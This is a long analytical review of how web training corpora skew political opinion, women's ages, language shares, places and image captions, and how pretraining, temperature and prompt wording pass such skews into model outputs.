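Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 articles from the most visited US news outlets, which human annotators had already rated. It identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a second set of 145 documents from Dolma, it identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Because it misses a larger share of left-leaning text, correcting for this makes the imbalance larger. In the Dolma 3 sample, it labelled 18,196 documents left and 10,260 right, a ratio of 1.77. Dividing each count by the share it identified in the news articles gives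 about 30,800 and 13,700, a ratio of 2.25. Using the shares from the second set gives a ratio of 1.95.

This correction ignores false alarms, which are neutral documents that the classifier wrongly labels left or right. The classifier labeled about 445,000 of the sampled documents neutral, while the gap between left and right is only 7,936 documents, or 1.8% of that number. If there were 7,936 false alarms and all were labeled left, the true numbers of left and right documents would be equal. If all were labeled right, the true ratio of left to right would be 7.8 to 1, and if they were split evenly, it would be 2.3 to 1.

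Nobody has measured the classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages. In the news test, it assigned a side to 14% of the neutral articles. The rate in Dolma 3 must be far lower, because 14% of the documents classified as neutral would be more than twice the number that the classifier put on either side. A lower rate makes sense because a hotel page is easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress. The second test set can't be used to estimate the rate because it contains no neutral documents. Ceron and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss less political text, since a later step that looks at specific policies would give them another chance to remove mistakes, but the left–right ratios come from the first step alone.

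Some evidence suggests that the false alarms fall on both sides. The published precision figures for the news test imply that the classifier wrongly labeled about 140 articles left and 120 right. If the web pages follow the same pattern, removing the errors would raise the ratio. But the instructions may also cause some pages to be wrongly labeled left. They list "death tax" as a right-wing term and "estate tax" as a left-wing one, although "estate tax" is the tax's official name in US law. The classifier might therefore rate an accountant's page explaining the estate tax as slightly left-wing.

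Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, show that false alarms can badly distort a count when the category is rare. They gave the same two models 200,000 documents from an earlier version of Dolma and asked them to pick out extremist speech. Under the broadest definition, Qwen flagged 526 documents and Gemma flagged 390. A third model, GPT-4o mini, checked these and agreed with only 241 of Qwen's flags and 217 of Gemma's. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had accepted, and judged ten to be extremist. Of the rest, six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news reports about extremists.

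Ordinary political text is over twenty times more common than the text Qwen flagged as extremist, so false alarms should make up a much smaller share of Ceron and colleagues' counts. *Beyond the pale* also suggests that the left's majority in ordinary political text may not hold for extremist text. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, although ten are too few to estimate a ratio.

The classifiers may also have political leanings of their own. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took an experiment first run on human annotators and repeated it with language models. They found that the name of a party changed how the models judged a political statement. The humans had shown this bias only towards extreme parties, while the models also showed it towards the centre-left and centre-right. These were older models, and the task was to judge whether statements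 were positive or negative, so the result shows only that the problem is possible.

Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that models trained to detect political bias tended to recognise the news source instead. Ceron and colleagues avoided one route to this error by giving their models written instructions instead of training them on labelled articles. But models trained on web text can probably still recognise articles from outlets such as Fox News, so the error remains possible.

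### Counting by outlet

Another way to measure slant is to look at where documents come from. Ceron and colleagues classified each of the 94 news outlets in their test set as left-leaning if annotators had rated more of its articles left than right. In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of documents and right-leaning outlets 0.20%, so about 85% of the documents from these two groups came from the left.

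That is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. A corpus with the same number of documents from every outlet would already be 79% left. Adjusting for the number of outlets on each side lowers the left's share to about 60%. An earlier version of the paper made this adjustment and got 59% for an older version of Dolma. The left still has a majority of roughly 1.5 to 1, which is close to the classifier's result.

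The paper describes the check both as covering all documents and as restricted to those the classifier had put on one side, so it is unclear how independent the check is. Either way, the 94 outlets can account for at most about a fifth of the political documents in Dolma 3. The rest must come from sites that nobody has rated, including smaller papers, blogs, forums and campaign groups.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, also counted by source, matching text in FineWeb to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, but got a different result. Hyperpartisan right-wing sources supplied 24.8% of tokens in a 2025 release and hyperpartisan left-wing sources 22.4%. In a 2020 release the two were almost level, at 19.3% and 18.9%. The paper does not give the denominator, but these are presumably shares of the text from rated sources, since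 right-wing news cannot make up a quarter of all web text.

These results do not necessarily contradict Ceron and colleagues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted tokens, looked only at strongly partisan sources and used a different corpus. There could easily be more mildly left-leaning pages overall while the most partisan sites are evenly divided. Haider et al. (2026) point out another weakness of such commercial ratings. They give each publisher one fixed score, so a newspaper's sports reports, opinion pages and 2005 archive all count the same.

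### The lean on particular issues

The ratio varies widely between issues. Ceron and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to classify whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. Two people annotated 200 documents to test the model. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for cuts in public spending. When the model classified a document as taking a position, it was right about 78% of the time on average, and 69% for law and order.

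These are the results for the Pile, with balance scores from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in support).

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,697 | 887 | +0.51 |
| More social welfare | 971 | 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
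| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, privatisation) | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

Ceron and colleagues count support for the first four policies, and opposition to the last four, as left-wing. All eight scores therefore lean left, but by very different amounts. On the environment, 3.4 documents support the left-wing position for every one that opposes it, while on migration the two sides are nearly equal.

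Jaebeom You, Jaewon Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Model in Bias*, studied 15 political topics in C4. They had a language model score each document several times, taking the role of a reader with particular political views each time, instead of asking it for one neutral judgement. They then used an equivalence test, which checks whether an average is close enough to the neutral point to count as balanced. They also found a left lean, which was strongest on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion.

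On economics, though, they found the text fairly balanced. Ceron and colleagues found that documents against free-market policies outnumber those in favour by almost three to one in the Pile and RefinedWeb. C4 and RefinedWeb both come from Common Crawl, so the gap is probably due to the different questions the two teams asked rather than to the text itself. Ceron and colleagues' category of "liberal economic policy" covers deregulation, privatisation, competition and free markets together, and someone who complains about a privatised water company may not oppose free markets in general.

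The role-playing method also shows how much a label can depend on the reader. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the example of an editorial on tax reform. A simulated left-wing opponent of tax rises scored it −0.2, slightly left of centre, while two simulated right-wing readers both scored it 0.6, clearly on the right. The summary is a secondary source, but one would expect human readers to disagree in this way too.

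### Do models share the slant of their corpora?

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues collected 239 statements from voting advice tools, the questionnaires that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement calls for free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, combined these with twelve sets of instructions and sampled thirty answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement from each model. The answers gave each model a score between −1 and +1 on the same eight policies. The correlation between the models' scores and those of the training text averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

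That is a high correlation, but it comes from only eight data points. If the points were independent, the usual 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.88 would run from 0.46 to 0.98. Eight policies from one political spectrum are not independent, so this interval is probably too narrow.

The corpora are also hard to tell apart. Their scores on the eight policies correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and at 0.997 for RefinedWeb and the Pile. Suppose a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, which in turn correlates at 0.96 with a corpus that the model never saw. The model's correlation with the unseen corpus must then lie within

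0.88 × 0.96 ± √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)),

that is, between 0.71 and 0.98. So the model would match the wrong corpus closely too, possibly better than its own.

The choice of policies also makes any two left-leaning sources likely to correlate, because the left-wing answer is support for four of the policies and opposition for the other four. A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side every time, scoring +1 on the first four policies and −1 on the rest, would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile, based on the scores in the table above. That is slightly higher than the average for the real models. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that a model has picked up its corpus's particular mix of opinions, since one would expect it if the text and the models both leaned left for any reason.

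Ceron and colleagues claim only an association between training text and model behaviour, which is all their design can support. Showing that the text causes the behaviour requires changing the text and retraining the model.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, also compare the models with people, which makes their design better in one respect. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on which 1,500 to 2,158 Americans had given their opinions. One case concerned whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

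For each case, Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents containing relevant keywords. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, scored each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour). On a sample of 80 documents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores. The researchers also prompted eight language models thirty times per case for an opinion on the case.

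Two of the eight models, both early versions of Olmo, were trained on Dolma, one of the five corpora, in exactly the form that Xu and colleagues searched. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the confidence interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80, so a real relationship is very likely, although it leaves about 60% of the variation between cases unexplained. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with any group of survey respondents. The answers of the two Olmo models and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched three of the corpora significantly more closely than they matched the respondents, on a test that accounts for the overlap between these comparisons.

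This partly addresses the problem in the eight-policy comparison. The three models resembled the web pages more closely than they resembled Democratic respondents, which should not happen if a model simply takes the left-wing side every time. They seem to share something more specific with the text, such as which arguments people usually make about a given case.

The match is not specific to a model's own corpus. Six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. These six included GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training text is unknown. Llama 3 70B's correlation with RedPajama (0.53) was not significantly different from its correlation with Democrats (0.48). BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora the researchers paired it with, perhaps because much of its training text was in other languages.

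Both studies also use a language model to score the documents, then compare those scores with language models' answers. If Llama and the models under test tend to read arguments about lethal injection in the same way, the document scores and the models' answers will agree more than they should. Checking more of the document scores by hand would help rule this out.

*From Data to Model in Bias* also compares C4 with models. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the correlations across the 15 topics are 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, and the Gemma correlation is not statistically significant. If those figures are right, the relationship is weaker than the average of 0.88 suggests.

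### What the imbalance may reflect

Some of the lean probably comes from who writes online and which text developers keep. The quality filter modelled on GPT-3's gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, and US city dwellers and graduates now tend to vote Democratic. Ziems and colleagues report that the English part of C4 draws heavily on Wikipedia, patents and US news, including the *New York Times*. But no one has traced the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 to their writers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

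Crawler blocking by news outlets may now be reducing the leftward slant. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 19.6% of left-leaning news outlets barred OpenAI's crawler in 2025, compared with 4.1% of right-leaning ones and 58% of neutral ones. If a news corpus had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, removing every outlet that bars the crawler would lower the ratio to about 1.5. The corpus would be closer to parity but also more polarised, because it would lose more than half of its neutral outlets.

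That projection depends on how one decides which sites are on the left. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also grouped about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. On this measure, 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning sites barred the crawler, compared with 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience. Both measures therefore show a loss of sites in the political middle, but only the first shows a shift to the right.

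The definition of "left" matters even more. Ceron and colleagues' instructions define it as a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive views, and "right" as a clear bias towards Republican or conservative views. But the corpora contain English from all over the world. A Conservative councillor in Britain can defend tax-funded healthcare for everyone, which is a left-wing position on an American scale. On a scale based on European parties, the same documents would give a lower ratio of left to right. On other subjects the error may go the other way. A Nigerian church newsletter that takes traditional marriage for granted would count as right-wing in the United States, though its readers may find it unremarkable.

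Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on which population the corpora are compared with. In Dolma 3, 64% of the political documents lean left (a left-to-right ratio of 1.77), as do 72% of those in the Pile. American voters divide fairly evenly between the two main parties, so both corpora under-represent the right relative to the US electorate. There is no obvious figure for comparing them with everyone who reads English.

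Balancing a corpus between parties overall would not necessarily balance it on each issue. A developer could bring the Pile's overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text down to 1 by adding only right-leaning text about migration, which is already close to balanced, and leave the ratio for the environment at 3.4 to 1.

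## How does web content misrepresent people and places?

Researchers can find distortions in the web's text and pictures by comparing them with facts about the world, where such facts exist. A census can show whether women who work in sales are younger than the men, for example, but no source gives the correct ratio of left-wing to right-wing documents. Researchers can also compare a model with the web to see whether it repeats the web's distortions or makes them worse. Comparing a model with its own training data is harder, because few developers release the data.

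### Women's ages

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nine language models and almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google, YouTube, Wikipedia, Flickr and IMDb. Women were represented as younger than men throughout, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

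The researchers built their largest set of images by searching Google for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and keeping the top 100 pictures for each. Three people judged the gender and age band of every face. On average, they placed women about a third of a band younger than men, and most of the adult bands were ten or twenty years wide. Make-up and photo filters could explain some of that gap, so the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birthdays are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, a film database, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia, so the gap isn't just an error by the people judging the faces. But if film studios cast younger women, even an accurate archive of film stars will show younger women.

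The comparison with the census is a better test of distortion. The census does not give separate ages for men and women in each occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to occupations and compared whole industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men on average in every census year they examined, but in Google Images the men were older. This comparison is imprecise because the census averages depend on how many people do each job, while the image averages gave every occupation equal weight. If many older women work in a few common jobs, women could be older across an industry even though men are older in most of its occupations.

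The text analysis relied on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Guilbeault and colleagues used the embeddings of OpenAI's GPT-2 Large to place all 3,495 categories on two scales, one from female to male and one from young to old. They wrote 50 sentences to define each end of a scale, such as "he is a boy" for the male end. The two scales had a correlation of 0.87, so categories with more male associations also tended to have older ones. In the census, the share of women in an occupation has no correlation with its median age, so text that reflected the workforce should give a figure much closer to 0.

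A correlation of 0.87 doesn't translate into a gap in years, and some of it may come from status. In the simpler models that the researchers also tested, including Word2Vec and GloVe, "senior" and "elder" helped define the old end of the scale, and both words can refer to rank. These models do little more than summarize which words occur near each other, and they showed the same pattern, which suggests that the association between women and youth is in the text itself. Nobody can tell whether GPT-2 exaggerates the association without separately measuring its training text.

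Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether the pictures affect people. In November 2023, 459 Americans each estimated the average age of workers in 22 occupations. Some first searched Google Images for a picture of each occupation and uploaded it, while a control group searched for things like apples and guitars. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after uploading a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading a picture of a man. These two differences add up to 2.39 years, not 5.46, and the article's main text does not explain the mismatch.

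Participants also chose their own pictures, so people who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have picked a young woman. A more cautious estimate accounts for these beliefs. The control group gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought women mostly did, and searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years.

In the last experiment, in June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most prompts included one of 32 names, half of them female, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. The results held at different settings of temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words and can itself exaggerate majority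 patterns.

The same model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, while young men scored below young women. Part of this pattern may be due to the model having already written more experience into the men's résumés. Giving it identical résumés with different names would separate that effect from bias in the scoring itself.

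Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias. Their evidence shows that its output differs from census data, but not that it is more biased than its training data, which OpenAI has not released. Reese's *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (2025), an article based on an interview with Guilbeault, acknowledges that companies' secrecy makes the source of such biases nearly impossible to identify. The nine models in the text analysis, which include BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-4, were trained on data collected between 2013 and 2023. Developers have since changed their data and post-training, so the 1.6-year gap may be larger, smaller or absent in current models.

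### Shares of languages

A language's presence on the web can be compared with its number of speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' language skills, lists languages' speaker numbers and their shares of pages in the March 2026 Common Crawl. Common Crawl reports that this crawl contains 1.97 billion pages, so the number of pages per thousand speakers can be roughly estimated.

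| Language | Share of pages | Speakers (millions) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1% | 1,500 | 540 |
| German | 6.0% | 135 | 870 |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 125 | 900 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 5.0% | 1,100 | 90 |
| Spanish | 4.7% | 560 | 160 |
| French | 4.6% | 310 | 290 |
| Polish | 2.0% | 40 | 1,000 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 | 35 |
| Tamil | 0.05% | 85 | 11 |
| Tagalog | 0.01% | 80 | 2 |

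English has by far the largest share of pages, but Polish, Japanese and German have more pages per speaker. The count of English speakers includes second-language speakers, many of whom presumably write mostly in their first language. Tagalog has so few pages partly because much of the Philippine web is in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives speakers as a share of the world total, using a slightly different set of page counts. English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, Russian 6.5% and 3.1%, Chinese 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic 0.7% and 4.1%.

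The imbalance persists among languages other than English. In FineWeb2, the non-English companion to FineWeb, 3.03% of documents are in Polish and 1.26% are in Standard Arabic, according to *Apertus* (2025), although Arabic has about nine times as many speakers as Polish. Some of the gap may be a counting error. Common Crawl automatically detects each page's main language, and Burkert and colleagues warn that its detector probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts.

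It is unclear whether Common Crawl over-represents English relative to the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19% as of April 2026. By that estimate, Common Crawl has twice the web's share of English and about a quarter of its share of Chinese. But W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, which would mean that Common Crawl slightly under-represents it.

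The counts differ partly because they use different units. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, so 100 sites have about 160 language versions. Counting only one language per site would miss 60 of them. Common Crawl considers English over-represented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to suggest sites for it to crawl.

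Models do better in languages with more web text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of three language models judged how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so going from 0.01% to 0.1% of pages goes with about as much improvement as going from 0.1% to 1%. Web text may not be the only reason, since developers also put more post-training effort into the large languages, as Burkert and colleagues point out. The study also found that the gap was narrowing in newer models.

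### Knowledge of places

A page's language doesn't reliably show which place it describes, since a page in English could be about Lagos or Leeds. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, searched the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 for signs of a region. They could assign a region to only 26% of the documents. Among those, the amount of text varied by a factor of more than 100 between regions. The largest combination of language and region was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546. British English probably ranked first because most American sites have .com addresses, which don't reveal a country.

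Even where text exists, it may come from very few sources. In 34% of the combinations that Al Ghussin and colleagues studied in detail, one website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied all of them, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated pages. The region labels are rough, however, and even in the highest-confidence group they matched the region declared in the page's code only 41% of the time.

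Common Crawl's own breakdown covers only web addresses with country endings such as .fr and .ng. In 2026, European endings account for 29.7% of pages and African ones for 0.61%, which is about twice Africa's share in 2017. Another 45% of pages have .com or .net addresses and could come from anywhere.

One would expect models to be less accurate about places with little text written about them. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models with English questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they were about 30 percentage points less accurate on Nigeria. Asking in a Nigerian language did not help. In Yorùbá, accuracy fell by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the other two countries, perhaps because accuracy on Nigeria was already lower. Accuracy on the UK and the US differed by at most one point, although there is presumably far more text about the US, so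 extra text about a country may add little beyond a certain amount.

In other tests, models introduced American assumptions without being asked. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on local facts in many countries. On average, 17.5% of responses gave the right local answer but added American norms as if they were necessary context. For example, an answer might give Spain's emergency number and then mention that Americans dial 911.

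*Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares models' stated opinions with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Of 66 countries and regions, the United States was the closest match for all six models, including the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. The margin was sometimes tiny, as with DeepSeek, whose alignment score was 0.911 for the United States and 0.908 for Chile. Chinese and American models might agree because they learned from much of the same web text, but developers also reuse each other's post-training data, which could also explain the agreement.

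The tilt towards the United States also appears in recommendations. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all ranked it first as a travel destination more often than any other country. ChatGPT also put it first for wine regions, ahead of France, Italy and Spain. But models do not favour it on every question. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models associated Western industrialised nations with credibility and resilience, but associated powerful countries, Western or not, with breaches of international law. The patterns were similar in English, Russian and Chinese. The paper suggests that English-dominated training data is the cause, which is plausible but untested.

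These tests of models' answers cannot show whether a model exaggerates the skew of its corpus, because none of them measures how the corpus covers the same questions. Web search might fill some of the gaps, but it has its own geographical skew. According to *Web search in Latin America* (2026), language models with web search drew on less local and less varied news in the region than search engines did.

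### Pictures and their captions

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures, and the best-known open collections of these are the LAION datasets. Researchers can inspect both the training data and the output of these models.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied captions for pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in a newer release of LAION and two other collections. They used a language model to work out each picture's country from place names in English captions. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated with the size of its economy (0.82). In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so keeping only English captions makes the skew worse.

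For a few of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues could compare the number of pictures for each country with estimates of how common the things are there. On average, about a third of countries had fewer pictures than the estimates implied. The researchers also had Stable Diffusion generate pictures for particular countries. These looked realistic but varied much less than real photographs. Having more training pictures of a country did not guarantee more variety among those pictures.

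Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION dataset. Men, and people whom an ethnicity classifier labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related and negative content. The ethnicity labels are subjective, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

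Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with Stable Diffusion and with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. A straight-line fit, based on how often men and women appeared in pictures captioned with particular words, predicted 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. This is a close link between data and output, but it does not show whether the models exaggerate the bias, because a straight line would still predict perfectly if a model doubled every imbalance in its data.

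One way to measure exaggeration is to compare the share of women in training pictures of engineers, for example, with their share in generated ones. By this measure, Stable Diffusion seems to exaggerate the gender imbalances in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) attributes much of this to differences between training captions and prompts. Captions often mention gender, while the prompts in these tests usually don't.

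Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of engineers. Of these, 100 are captioned "female engineer". The other 900 are captioned just "engineer", and 90 of them show women. Women therefore appear in 190 pictures, or 19%. An image generator that has learned these captions perfectly will produce a woman 10% of the time when someone types "engineer". That matches the share of women in the pictures with that caption, but it makes the generator seem to have nearly halved the share of women in the collection.

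In the real data, little exaggeration remained when the prompts were training captions. The finding covers one family of generators and one kind of bias, and people who type "engineer" still get a smaller share of women than the training pictures contain. But it affects how a developer should correct the bias. In the invented collection, adding another 100 pictures with the caption "female engineer" would raise the overall share of women to 26% but probably do little for the plain prompt "engineer". Captioning those 100 pictures "engineer" instead would raise the share for that prompt from 10% to 19%.

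## How does a skew in training text become a skew in answers?

An image generator that has learned its training data perfectly draws women as often as they appear in training images whose captions match the prompt. Similarly, pretraining pushes a language model towards expressing opinions in the proportions found in corpus text that resembles the prompt. The phrasing of the question and the method a chatbot uses to pick its words can then shift those proportions a long way.

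### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining works by lowering a number called the loss, which averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens),

where N is the number of positions. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the lowest possible loss equals the conditional entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains even when one knows everything that came before.

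Suppose that "the new tax is" continues with "fair" in a share f of cases and with "unfair" in the rest, and that the model gives "fair" a probability of q. The average loss at this point is

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q).

The slope of the loss with respect to q is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below f, positive when q is above f, and zero when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability matches the frequency in the corpus. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for any number of possible continuations. If f is 0.64, the loss is 0.653 at q = 0.64, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.896 at q = 0.9. Pretraining thus penalises a model for being either more balanced or more one-sided than its corpus.

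The proof treats every context separately, as if the model kept a table with one row for each possible context. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the rows of such a table for a real corpus. But long passages rarely occur twice, so most rows would contain a single example. A model therefore has to pool examples from contexts it treats as similar, and the proof does not determine which contexts it will pool.

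Real base models still come fairly close to the ideal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that they are often calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers they assign a 70% probability are correct. Some of the remaining error may favour majorities. For *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of several artificial languages whose true frequencies they knew. Most models produced less varied text than the language itself, but those trained on the smallest samples produced more varied text.

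### How picking words can exaggerate a majority

Ceron and colleagues classified 64% of Dolma 3's political documents as left-leaning and 36% as right-leaning. Suppose a base model has learned exactly this split and gets a question where the first word of the answer, "yes" or "no", determines which side the answer takes. If the program draws that word at random according to the model's probabilities, 64% of answers will lean left and 36% will lean right.

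The program can also change the temperature, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a rescaling of the probabilities before the draw. With temperature T, the probability of option i becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares both, which gives 0.41 and 0.13, then divides each by their sum, which gives 76% and 24%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Every answer then leans left, even though more than a third of the documents lean right.

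However, greedy decoding favours the most likely wording, which may not express the majority opinion. Suppose left-leaning answers start in four different ways, each with a probability of 16%, while right-leaning answers always start with the same word, at 36%. Greedy decoding then produces only right-leaning answers, and at a temperature of 0.5, 56% of answers lean right. Both settings favour a side that always uses the same slogan over one that makes its case in many different ways.

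Measurements on real models show a smaller effect. For *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, write stories. The protagonist was female in 78.6% of them at a temperature of 1 and in 81.7% under greedy decoding. If gender depended on one choice with the same odds in every story, greedy decoding would have raised the share to 100%. But the more likely gender presumably differs between prompts, so greedy decoding still produces some male protagonists.

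In assistants, temperature often matters little because the probabilities are already extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered opinion questions in the role of various people. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. It also failed to produce a 30–70 split when the researchers asked for one. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 99%, a temperature of 1.5 lowers this only to 96%. *B-score* (2025) found that even at that temperature, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept favouring the digit 7 and the name Biden over 1,000 separate queries.

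Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured this concentration by asking 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick any word. On average, the most popular answer to a request made up 63% of responses. It would have made up 12% if models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 answers to the request for a vegetable.

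That comparison doesn't refute the derivation above, because the derivation concerns frequency in context, and "carrot" may well be the more common word in lists of vegetables. But the models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees, compared with 31% of first answers in a survey of American students. Parikh then examined open models at several stages of training. Among about six leading answers per category, base models already ranked the models' most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the largest of these models, later training on example dialogues raised that answer's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. The preference therefore seems to come from pretraining, and later training seems to add some of the exaggeration.

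A stable answer can also give a false impression of certainty. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people between −10 and +10 on an economic and a social scale. They used 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. For the larger models, lowering the temperature made answers to any one prompt more consistent, but small changes to the prompt made more difference, so the total variation in the scores barely changed. An auditor who asks each question once, at a temperature of 0, will therefore miss much of a model's uncertainty.

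### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The model's probabilities depend on the context, which includes the question's wording. Suppose a phrase is five times as likely to appear in a right-leaning document as in a left-leaning one. Among Dolma 3's political documents, the odds of right to left are 10,260 to 18,196, or 0.56. By Bayes' rule, finding the phrase multiplies these odds by five, to 2.8, or a 74% probability that the document leans right. A well-trained model should then give more weight to right-leaning continuations, even though its corpus as a whole leans left.

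The table shows the share of left-leaning answers from this imaginary model, assuming left-leaning wording has an equally strong effect in the other direction.

| Method of picking words | Left-leaning wording | Neutral wording | Right-leaning wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 64% | 26% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99% | 76% | 11% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 0% |

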